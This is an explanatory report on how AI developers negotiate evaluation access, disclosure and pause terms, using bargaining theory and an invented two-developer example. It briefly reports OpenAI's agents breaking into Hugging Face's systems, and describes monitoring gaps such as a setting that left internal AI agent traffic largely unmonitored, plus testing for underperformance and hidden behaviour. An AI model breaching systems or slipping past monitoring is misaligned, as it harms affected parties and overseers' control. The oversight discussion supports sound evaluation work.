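# How AI developers bargain over safety commitments and evaluation access

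## What do AI developers bargain over?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) take part most often in talks about safety; the group also includes xAI, Meta and Microsoft. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. They also negotiate with one another and with outside testers over what each will do to keep its models from causing serious harm, and how others could check. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing coordination on safety for several weeks. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry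 Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

The list of things that rivals could agree on is long. The legal scholar Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, names joint testing, the sharing of incidents, the exchange of safety methods, pooled computing power, pauses and common technical standards. Most of the hard bargaining concerns three kinds of terms:

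- **Evaluation access** is permission for an outsider to test a model, and the depth of that permission.
- **Disclosure** covers what a developer must tell rivals, evaluators, governments or the public, and who may black out parts of it.
- **Pause terms** are the conditions under which a developer stops or slows training or release, and under which it resumes.

### Levels of evaluation access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this input-and-output access black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and the means to retrain the model. The levels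 below follow their ordering, but divide the most limited access into finer steps and add one level beyond the fullest.

**Public interface.** The tester uses the same application programming interface (API) as any paying customer, a channel through which software sends prompts and receives answers. This shows how the finished product behaves with its safeguards in place, but not what the model could do without them. Limits on the number of queries may also leave too few answers for a statistically sound result. The host reveals little about its model, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which outsiders used API access to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data, or distil the model, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation matters most when the tester is a competitor. When OpenAI and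 Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the two companies later discussed a contract that would have paired API access to commercial models with a promise not to retain the other side's data.

**Interface with safeguards off.** The developer disables the filters that screen prompts and answers, or supplies a "helpful-only" version that never went through harmlessness training. The tester can then estimate the upper bound of the model's dangerous abilities and compare this version with the ordinary one to see how much protection the filters provide. A dishonest tester could use the same version to help plan a cyberattack. Leaked notes on how to get around the filters would help attackers, and a published transcript of the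 model's worst answers is bad publicity even if no customer could have produced it.

**Unreleased model.** Only testing before release can still change the decision to release, but its typical drawback is delay. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that failed. But a long evaluation ties up the developer's staff and may run into the release date. The developer may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, so that the version tested differs from the one released. A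 rival developer that tested the model would also learn how good the next product is.

**Reasoning traces and internals.** A reasoning trace is the text a model generates on its way to an answer. It helps a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. Charnock and colleagues still count it as black-box access. Deeper access includes the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and its activations, the numerical states inside it as it processes a prompt. A tester can use these to find hidden behaviour that questioning alone misses. Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon find it hard to verify developers' claims about loss of control. Such access also increases the risk to the developer, because word probabilities can be enough to infer a model's size and architecture, and activations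 combined with training signals might allow a skilled tester to recover some of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having the tester come to them.

**Employee-like access.** An embedded evaluator is an outside safety evaluator with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that only this level of access shows how a company uses and supervises its own models. Their best example comes from March 2026, when a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic and found that changing a single software setting caused the company's systems to misclassify the traffic of its internal AI agents, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. Someone who didn't know the company's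 infrastructure would have been unlikely to look there. But the developer cannot fully control what an embedded evaluator learns. Evaluators overhear conversations, employees say more informally than in a formal interview, and a court may later order the evaluator to hand over records. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a developer that accepts embedded evaluators takes on reputational and legal risks that a developer that refuses them avoids, which is a reason to want rivals to sign the same terms. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the companies were in practice giving less than the full access they had promised, because they had intellectual property to hide.

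Besides deeper access to a model, a tester can ask for more queries or the use of a larger auditing model. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the auditor had to measure whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor improved the result more than deeper access did, so a developer could refuse deeper access and offer the others instead. But access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. For spotting lies by language models, seeing one hidden layer was crucial, but seeing more was not. These results come from about 3,000 small classifiers and four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They show that queries or auditor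 size can sometimes substitute for access, but not how much of either a frontier model would require. They also suggest that extra queries will not satisfy a tester who suspects a developer of cheating, because queries are the poorest substitute for access in that task.

### Disclosure and pause terms

AI developers bargain over what outside evaluators may publish, since access is of little use to the public if the findings stay private. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the parties agreed on seven questions beforehand, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with the evaluator METR lets METR publish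 without prior approval, and Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

Developers often want to withhold the information their rivals would most like to read. In November 2026, METR reported in a heavily redacted document that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder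 to check. The safety and commercial arguments both support redaction here, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight each carried.

Developers negotiating a pause have to agree on what triggers it, which activity stops, and what ends it. Many already have internal rules of this type. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes frameworks in which a developer adds safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. In the joint version that Felstead discusses, a developer whose model fails a threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them pause until the risk is under control.

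Developers do not agree on which activity should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed slowing the growth of capabilities but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay, then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. These are different deals, because withholding a finished model reduces a company's sales without changing its research lead, whereas slowing training slows its research.

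### More than a prisoner's dilemma

Press accounts usually describe the bargaining more simply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international framework to slow development, and described the developers' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each developer chooses between slowing down and racing. Each would most like to race while its rival slows, followed by both slowing, both racing, and slowing alone. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both race, even though both would prefer the outcome in which they both slow down.

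Much of the demand for access and disclosure arises because a developer will not slow down if it cannot see whether its rival has. The prisoner's dilemma has only one outcome in which both sides slow down, but developers could slow down together in many ways. They could slow training or release, for a fixed time or until some test is passed, with shallow or deep inspection. Several of these deals may be better for everyone than no deal, and the parties can still rank them in opposite orders. An inspector who caught every breach would remove the dilemma, but the developers would still have to bargain over which rule the inspector should check.

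Much of the disagreement comes from developers' positions in the race. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", a description that appeals to whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's own company was winning the race at the time. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to uphold American hegemony (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Even if Amodei is sincere, a six-month pause for everyone would leave the developers in the same order. A rule that stops each developer at a given level of capability would instead narrow the leader's advantage, because the leader would get there first and have to wait while the others caught up. Full disclosure is also riskier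 for the leader, which has more worth copying.

### Developers A and B

An invented example makes the conflict easier to follow. Developer A leads and developer B follows. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a party once it has counted everything it cares about, here revenue, reputation and safety. The *no-deal outcome* is what each party gets if the talks end without agreement: 30 for A, which can race on from in front, and 10 for B. Any of three possible deals is worth 100 to the two together. (Adding payoffs in this way assumes a common unit, such as money.)

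| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's gain over no deal | B's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 30 | 10 | – | – |
| Both stop training for the same six months | 70 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Each stops when its own model reaches a set capability level | 50 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Both disclose incidents and training methods in full | 35 | 65 | 5 | 55 |

The *surplus* is the total value of a deal minus the sum of the no-deal payoffs, here 100 − 40 = 60. Each of the three deals creates the full surplus and leaves both developers better off than they would be with no deal (top row). But A would choose the six-month stop and B would choose the full disclosure, and nothing in the table makes either choice unreasonable. The example also assumes that a surplus exists. If A expected more than 70 from racing on, it would reject all three deals, and the developers would have nothing to bargain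 over.

The economist Thomas Schelling used "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, whether or not anyone haggles over a price. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses this broad sense to model bargaining between AI agents. In its account, which fits companies just as well, bargaining fails when both sides lock in demands that cannot both be met, such as 50 and 70 per cent of the resource, and each falls back on whatever it had planned for that case. If A holds out for the six-month stop and B for full disclosure, A gets 30, B gets 10, and they forgo the 60.

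How the developers feel about an offer may depend on more than its payoffs. A *reference point* is the level against which a party counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. If A believes it is owed 50, it will see the 35 in the bottom row as a loss of 15, even though 35 is 5 more than it would get with no deal. *Loss aversion*, which means giving more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size, would make A even more willing to walk away.

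A and B can also bring in a third party. A *mediator* hears both sides and makes proposals it cannot enforce, so either developer could refuse if it suggested the capability rule. An *arbitrator* makes a decision that the parties have agreed in advance to follow, so if it chose the capability rule, A would have to accept 50 instead of the 70 it wanted.

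## How does the no-deal outcome set each side's share?

Developers A and B would both do better than no deal under any split of the 100 that gives A between 30 and 90 and B the rest. Economists have narrowed this range in two ways. Some list the properties a reasonable settlement should have and find the division that has all of them. Others specify who can make which offer and when, then work out what self-interested parties would do. In most of these models, a party gets more if failing to agree would hurt it less. The models differ over whether failure means carrying on as before or walking away for good.

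### Splitting the surplus

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), reduced a negotiation to two things: the set of payoff pairs that the parties could agree on, and the no-deal outcome. He then set four conditions, or axioms, for a solution:

- Efficiency: the parties do not pass up a deal that would make one of them better off and neither worse off.
- Symmetry: two parties in identical positions get identical payoffs.
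- Independence of scale: measuring one party's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would pick a certain deal from a long list, they also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over no deal. If *x* stands for a party's payoff from the deal and *d* for its no-deal payoff, they maximise

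(*x*_A − *d*_A) × (*x*_B − *d*_B).

In the example, the two gains always add up to the surplus of 60. If A gains *g*, B gains 60 − *g*, and the product *g*(60 − *g*) equals 900 − (*g* − 30)². It is largest when *g* is 30, so each developer gains 30. A gets 60 and B gets 40. For any fixed total *T* that the parties can divide freely, the rule becomes

*x*_A = ½ (*T* + *d*_A − *d*_B).

Each side therefore gains half a point in the deal for every point that its own no-deal payoff rises or the other side's falls. Suppose A pulls further ahead in the race and its no-deal payoff rises from 30 to 50. The surplus shrinks to 40, A gets 70, and B gets 30. B gets 10 less than before, even though its own no-deal payoff hasn't changed.

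None of the three deals in the earlier table gives exactly 60 and 40. The six-month stop (70 and 30) and the capability rule (50 and 50) both have a product of gains of 800, while full disclosure (35 and 65) has only 275, so Nash's rule ties the first two and ranks full disclosure last. The developers could still reach 60 and 40 if A paid B 10 on top of the six-month stop, or if they tossed a fair coin between the stop and the capability rule. The coin toss works because Nash measured payoffs in a kind of utility that values a gamble at its average payoff.

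Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, offers a reason why a self-interested company would settle for half the surplus, which axioms do not explain. In his model, each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that the talks collapse. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse, so it has more reason to soften, until the shares are equal. If one party is more risk-averse than the other, it gets less.

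### When the best possible deal also counts

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the easiest of Nash's axioms to dispute. Suppose no deal can give A more than 70, perhaps because B's investors would veto any stop longer than six months. Nash's solution stays at 60 and 40, since that deal is still available. B could object that A has lost its best possible outcomes while B has lost none, so B should now get more than 40.

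In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with a requirement that if new deals raise the most A can get at every level of B's payoff, A must not end up with less than before. Their solution is based on each party's best case, which is the most it could get while the other still receives its no-deal payoff. With the cap, A's best case is 70, a gain of 40 over its no-deal payoff of 30. B's best case is also 70, a gain of 60 over its no-deal payoff of 10. The solution divides the surplus in proportion to these possible gains, 40 to 60, so A gains 24 and B gains 36. A therefore gets 54 and B gets 46. Without the cap, A's best case would be 90, both possible gains would be 60, and the two solutions would give the same split.

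The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can give different results if a regulator rules out the terms that favour the leader most. Under Nash's solution, the leader loses nothing unless it would have won those terms, whereas under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution its share falls even if it would not have. Neither solution is a forecast, and each side could cite the one that favours it.

### The cost of waiting

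Nash's 1950 solution does not model the parties' offers. Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) does, by having the parties take turns. A proposes a division, and B accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. The parties get nothing until they agree, and they value an agreement less the later it comes. A *discount factor* of 0.9 means that 100 in the next round is worth 90 now.

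Let A's discount factor be 0.9 and B's 0.8, which makes B the less patient of the two. A party that proposes will offer just enough to stop the other from waiting for its own turn. Call A's share *a* when A proposes, and B's share *b* when B proposes. Then A must leave B with 0.8*b*, and B must leave A with 0.9*a*:

1 − *a* = 0.8*b* and 1 − *b* = 0.9*a*.

The solution is *a* = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.28, or 71 per cent. A asks for this share in its opening offer, which leaves B 29 per cent. B accepts at once because 29 per cent now is worth as much to it as the 36 per cent it could claim on its own turn a round later.

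Part of A's advantage comes from making the first offer. If B made it, A would get 64 per cent. If the time between offers shrank towards zero and each party stayed as impatient as before, A would get about 68 per cent whoever went first. If the parties were also equally patient, each would get half.

A developer may be impatient for an ordinary reason, such as a fixed release date. If it wants an outside evaluation finished before then, it loses more from each week of talks than a rival with nothing to launch. It should therefore expect to concede more, even if its technology is better.

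The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of loss that delay causes. Rubinstein also studied parties that lose a fixed amount each round. If A loses 2 per round and B loses 3, and A moves first, A takes all of the 100. If A's loss rises to 4, A gets only 3. Real negotiators probably won't reach such extremes. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness influenced the outcome alongside rational calculation. The players' behaviour fitted a model in which players are biased towards refusing unfair offers.

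### Leaving the talks, or earning during them

An outside option is something a party can take only by leaving the talks for good. For example, A might be able to leave B out and sign a safety pact with a third developer, C. Economists often used the value of such an option as the no-deal payoff in Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called this naive. In their strategic analysis, an outside option does not affect the deal unless the party would really use it.

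Two equally patient developers that earn nothing during the talks and exchange offers quickly would split a total of 100 equally. If A can leave for 30, B still has no reason to offer more than 50, because A would lose 20 by leaving. If A can leave for 55, B has to match that but doesn't have to exceed it, so A gets 55 and B gets 45. With B's no-deal payoff at 10, the conventional method would have given A 60 in the first case and 72.5 in the second. Economists call the conventional answer "split-the-difference" and the strategic one "deal-me-out".

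AI developers can mostly get their no-deal payoffs without leaving the talks, because they go on selling their models and training new ones while their representatives negotiate. Suppose the 30 and the 10 in the example are what A and B would earn in total if they talked forever without agreeing. Delay then postpones only the surplus, because they earn the rest anyway. Equally patient developers split that surplus equally, which gives Nash's 60 and 40. Nash's formula therefore fits companies that keep selling while they talk, with their continuing earnings as the no-deal payoffs. An outside option, which a company can take only by leaving the talks, just sets a minimum for its share.

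| A without a deal | B without a deal | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 30 during the talks | Earns 10 during the talks | 60 | 40 |
| Could leave for 30 | Could leave for 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Could leave for 55 | Could leave for 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Earns 30, could also leave for 55 | Earns 10 during the talks | 60 | 40 |
| Earns 30, could also leave for 65 | Earns 10 during the talks | 65 | 35 |

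A already expects 60 from a deal with B, so mentioning a possible pact with C worth 55 would not improve A's terms. The pact would have to be worth more than 60. But if an outside event, such as a new law, could end the talks at any moment, what each side would get afterwards also works like a no-deal payoff, and even a modest alternative then helps.

These figures also treat earnings as fixed, although developers can cut prices or bring a launch forward while they negotiate. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds such choices to Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, which has a single equilibrium. If the parties are patient enough, the expanded model can have several equilibria, including wasteful ones in which rational, fully informed parties delay a deal. Some versions still lead to immediate agreement. For developers that compete during the talks, the split of 60 and 40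 is therefore a benchmark, and the actual result may depend on how each expects the other to compete.

### Threats

A party can also try to change the no-deal outcome. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his theory to parties that first commit to what they will do if the talks fail, and then bargain with those threats in place.

Suppose A can commit to withdrawing a service that B's products rely on if the talks fail, much as OpenAI threatened to do to the coding tool Cursor. Withdrawal would cost A 5 in lost sales and cost B 15. The no-deal payoffs drop to 25 for A and −5 for B, and the surplus grows to 80. Each side gains 40 from a deal, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. The threat raises A's payoff by 5, half the difference between the harm to B and the harm to A, and A never has to carry it out. If withdrawal instead cost A 15 and B 5, the threat would lower A's payoff to 55.

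The threat works only if A can commit to it. Once the talks have failed, A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing, so B has good reason to doubt that it will. A can make the threat more believable, for instance by signing a contract that obliges it to withdraw the service or by making a public announcement that would be embarrassing to take back. These steps also make the threat harder to drop if the talks fail for some other reason.

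If B can also threaten a step that would lower its own no-deal payoff by 5 and A's by 15, the two threats cancel out and the deal returns to 60 for A and 40 for B. Neither developer gains from the threats, but a breakdown would now leave A with 10 and B with −10, instead of 30 and 10.

Threats can even leave a party worse off than if nobody had bargained. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) shows that Nash's solution with threats sometimes gives worse results than each party pursuing its own interests. In the example, if A's threat would take 75 from B instead of 15, A would get 95 and B only 5, half the 10 that B would have had with no negotiation and no threat. B would accept, because refusing would leave it with −65.

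### How people respond to no-deal payoffs

In laboratory experiments, people use a strong bargaining position less than these models predict. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs*, had participants divide a sum of money with changing opponents. Both sides knew the sum and what each would get without an agreement. The experimenters drew the no-deal payoffs at random each round, between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum.

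Some pairs played the Nash demand game, in which both parties name their demands at the same time. If the demands total no more than the sum available, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their no-deal payoffs. Other pairs bargained freely, sending proposals until one side accepted or time ran out. In both versions, theory predicts that a party gets 5 more when its no-deal payoff rises by 10. The actual gain was about 2 in the demand game and about 3 in free bargaining. A rise in the opponent's no-deal payoff also had a smaller effect than predicted.

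The gap persisted even with practice, and moderate changes in the stakes made no difference. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion could not explain the gap, but a simple model in which people also care about what the other side gets could explain it.

The appeal of an even split seems to be a large part of the explanation. In a follow-up study, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, mostly students, bargained over £10. They first earned their no-deal payoffs in a letter-coding task that paid 15 pence for each string of letters. One member of each pair had an easier version, and in about a quarter of the pairs one person earned more than £5. An even split would have given that person less money than no deal, and loss aversion would make that loss even harder to accept.

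Even splits made up 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent in free bargaining when neither no-deal payoff exceeded half the sum. When one did, the figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent. The participants' overall response to no-deal payoffs, as a share of what theory predicts, rose at the same time:

| | Demand game | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither no-deal payoff above half the sum | 27% | 67% |
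| One no-deal payoff above half the sum | 70% | 82% |

Only the 82 per cent figure was statistically consistent with a full response. Free bargaining also produced agreement more often, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 62 per cent in the demand game. In the demand game, each party has to guess what the other will ask for, and half is the obvious guess.

Neither A nor B has a no-deal payoff above half of the 100. If they behaved like the Aberdeen participants, A would get roughly 57 after free bargaining and 53 after simultaneous demands, instead of 60. The leader would still have an advantage, but a smaller one than Nash's formula predicts.

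Companies may be less restrained than the participants in Aberdeen, who were anonymous, had two minutes for free bargaining and could exchange only numbers. Anbarci and Feltovich also describe a 1985 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, in which people exploited a strong position more when they had earned it, and especially when the instructions made clear that exploiting it was acceptable. A company's negotiator has usually had such instructions from the start. But Hoffman and Spitzer's earlier participants bargained face to face, and many split the money evenly even when this left one side well below its no-deal payoff. Executives who know each other and expect to meet again may feel some of the same pressure to split evenly.

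An even split is also less obvious in a deal about safety than in a division of £10, where participants can see it at once. The six-month stop looks equal but favours A, and the capability rule gives both developers the same payoff even though it looks unequal. Developers could therefore also argue over which terms are even.

The evidence on outside options is mixed. Binmore and colleagues' experiment favoured deal-me-out over split-the-difference. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2015) tested four models of agreements that rest on honesty alone, among people who want to keep their word but feel tempted to break it. A version of deal-me-out that accounts for those temptations did best. This result is useful to AI developers because their promises to one another are often informal.

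But Kahn and Murnighan (1993) found less support for the theory in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*. They tested 32 combinations of the discount factor, the risk of breakdown, the outside option, the freedom to leave and the order of moves. The results largely contradicted the exact predictions, and players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Behaviour shifted in the predicted direction, but by only 48 to 88 per cent of the predicted amount, depending on the measure. Taken together, the experiments support the direction of these effects much better than their size.

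A strong no-deal position can hurt a developer when more than two negotiate, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did in 2026. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2015) compares unanimity with majority rule. Under unanimity, a party with a higher no-deal payoff gets more because it can veto any offer below that payoff. Under majority rule, a higher no-deal payoff can reduce what the party expects to get. The others would have to offer it more to win its vote, so they are likely to leave it out, according to the University of Nottingham's summary of the study. Experiments with three players supported both predictions. The leading developer would therefore do best to insist that a safety deal requires everyone's agreement, while the other two could gain from a rule that lets any two go ahead.

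## Why do talks fail when a deal would leave everyone better off?

In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, the two sides reach a deal in the first round. They can do so because they know each other's payoffs, trust the deal to hold and can change their demands from one round to the next. Real developers hide their costs, may break their promises and sometimes tie themselves to a demand they can't drop. Any of these can prevent a deal, even when many deals would leave both sides better off.

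### Private information

Suppose A wants to test B's unreleased model. Access is worth 70 to A. B would lose either 20 or 60 by granting it, depending on what the testers would find, such as an undisclosed incident or a training method worth copying. Only B knows which, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes a single offer, in money or something B values, and B accepts or rejects it.

Suppose a deal is worth 70 to A and costs B either 20 or 60, with equal probability, and A doesn't know which. If A offers 20, B accepts only when its cost is 20, so A gains 50 half the time, or 25 on average. If A offers 60, B always accepts, but A gains only 10. A does best to offer 20, so the talks fail half the time, even though a deal would always create value. A would offer 60 only if it thought the chance of the lower cost was below one in five.

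B can't solve this by telling A that its cost is 60, because B would have the same reason to say so if its cost were 20. B would have to prove the claim, which might mean showing A the incident report or the training method that B wanted to keep from it.

Fixing the price at 65 would save this deal, because both sides would accept that price regardless of B's cost. But A would gain only 5, so it has no reason to give up the right to make the offer. The deal fails because A uses that right to try for a better price.

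In other cases no procedure is good enough. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one buyer and one seller of a single object. Each knows its own value for the object, but only the range and probabilities of the other's value. Suppose the two ranges overlap, so that either party may value the object more. If both may refuse to take part and no outsider adds money, no way of bargaining can guarantee that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more.

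The theorem covers every possible sequence of offers and counter-offers. Whatever the parties achieve by bargaining strategically, a coordinator could also achieve by asking for their true values in confidence and then making their moves for them. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore had to examine only procedures in which neither party gains by lying. In such a procedure, a buyer who values the object highly must do at least as well by being honest as by pretending to value it less, and a seller with a low cost must do at least as well by being honest as by exaggerating that cost. The gains needed to keep both parties honest add up to more than the trade is worth.

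The theorem doesn't cover the example with costs of 20 and 60, because A's value of 70 exceeds both. It does apply if A's value and B's cost can each be any number from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Suppose A and B each name a price at the same time, and trade halfway between the two prices if A's is higher. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, A offers two-thirds of its value plus about 8, and B asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25. If A's value is 70, it offers 55. If B's cost is 20, it asks for about 38, and they trade at about 47. If B's cost is 60, it asks for 65 and the talks fail.

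The two sides trade only when A's value exceeds B's cost by at least 25. As a result, 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but these account for only 16 per cent of the total value because they are the deals with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure creates more value on average in this case.

The theorem's assumptions fit AI developers imperfectly. Myerson and Satterthwaite treat the two values as independent, but a more advanced model is probably both more useful for A to test and more damaging for B to expose. They also assume that neither party minds risk. Garratt and Pycia argue in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their private information has little effect on their payoffs. So the theorem doesn't prove that talks over access must sometimes fail, but B still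 has a reason to overstate what it would lose by granting access.

One remedy is an outside subsidy. In the 0-to-100 case, the smallest subsidy that works is about 17 per negotiation, which equals the average possible gain from trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites a 1991 result by McAfee that a third party with no inside knowledge can make efficient trade possible by covering the gap, provided the expected gains are large. A government might think the subsidy worthwhile, since safety tests benefit the public in ways that A's 70 doesn't include.

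A cheaper remedy is to settle the terms before B learns its own cost, for example before it trains the model. At that point, B would gain 25 on average from the fixed price of 65. B could pay A 22 in advance for agreeing to that price, which would leave B with an average gain of 3. A would have 27, more than the 25 it expects from making its own offer. But if B's cost turns out to be 60, B loses 17 overall and will want to withdraw, so the remedy works only if it can't. A mediator might help later by hearing both sides in confidence, if both trust it with their secrets.

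### Promises that are hard to enforce

The political scientist Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states trying to cooperate almost always have to settle on one of many possible agreements and then keep each other from cheating on it. Earlier scholars had stressed that states are less likely to cheat when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they have more to lose. Fearon accepted this, but pointed out that a long future also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, because it would benefit from them for longer.

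In his model, the parties can choose between only two deals and disagree about which is better. Each holds out until one gives in. A and B are in this position if A insists on the six-month stop (70 for A, 30 for B) and B insists on the capability rule (50 each). Applying the model requires treating these payoffs as yearly amounts and assuming that the developers would renew whichever deal they chose. While they hold out, A gets 30 a year instead of the 50 it could have by giving in, and B gets 10 instead of 30, so each loses 20 a year. The developer that wins then gets 20 a year more than if it had given in.

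Either developer could cheat after they agree. Assume that cheating brings an extra 20 a year until the other developer notices, and that the deal then ends for good. Under both deals, the developer with the worse terms gets 20 a year more than with no deal. It will keep its promise only if the extra 20 a year before detection is worth no more to it than the 20 a year it would lose afterwards.

| Value today of 100 due in a year | Longest detection time at which neither cheats | Average standoff before a deal |
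|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 75 | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 50 | 1 year | 9 months |

More patient developers (top row) can sustain a deal even if breaches go undetected for years, but they also take years to agree on one. The standoff figures come from the equilibrium in which neither side is certain to concede at the start. Each developer then expects to get only what it would by conceding on the first day, which is 50 for A and 30 for B. The other 20 is lost in the standoff, however patient they are.

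Fearon's model also has equilibria in which one side gives in sooner, so delay is not inevitable. If A and B could also propose intermediate deals and knew each other's payoffs, most models would predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a side can hold out to show that it can manage without one. Fearon acknowledged that bargaining theory had no clear answer for this case.

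Fearon found some support in trade history. The last three rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade stalled mainly over who would make concessions, rather than over fear of cheating. But he warned against concluding that cheating rarely matters. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable don't negotiate seriously, so researchers who study serious negotiations mostly see cases where enforcement looked manageable.

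Access deals are hard to enforce because one side can break its promise with little chance of being caught. Mint, citing unnamed sources, reported that a contract between OpenAI and Anthropic included one such promise, not to retain data. A host can log every query a tester sends, but not what the tester later does with the answers. If the tester added them to its training data, the host might find out years later or never. If the host can never detect a breach, the threat of losing future access won't deter the tester, however much it values that access. The tester can check one part of the host's promise more easily, because it notices at once if its access stops working. It may take much longer to notice that the host has supplied a weaker version of the model.

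Developers that foresee this would probably limit themselves to terms they can check. Fearon cites a similar argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states cooperate only as deeply as they expect they can enforce. AI developers would therefore favour tests of models already on sale, where a breach does the least damage. Good compliance with such shallow deals would be weak evidence that deeper ones would survive.

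Faster detection would help, but it requires more inspection. To check that A has deleted B's data, B or its representative would have to look inside A's systems, which would expose A's secrets in turn. The developers would then have to bargain over that access too.

They could also sign shorter deals. In Fearon's model, parties agree sooner when the gains will last only a limited time, because they have less time to enjoy better terms. But a short deal also gives a cheat less to lose. If a breach of a one-year deal stays hidden for eight months, the cheat gains about 13 in that time, at 20 a year, and loses about 7 over the remaining four months, at the same rate. The prospect of renewal would give the cheat more to lose, but it would also give the parties a reason to hold out for good terms again.

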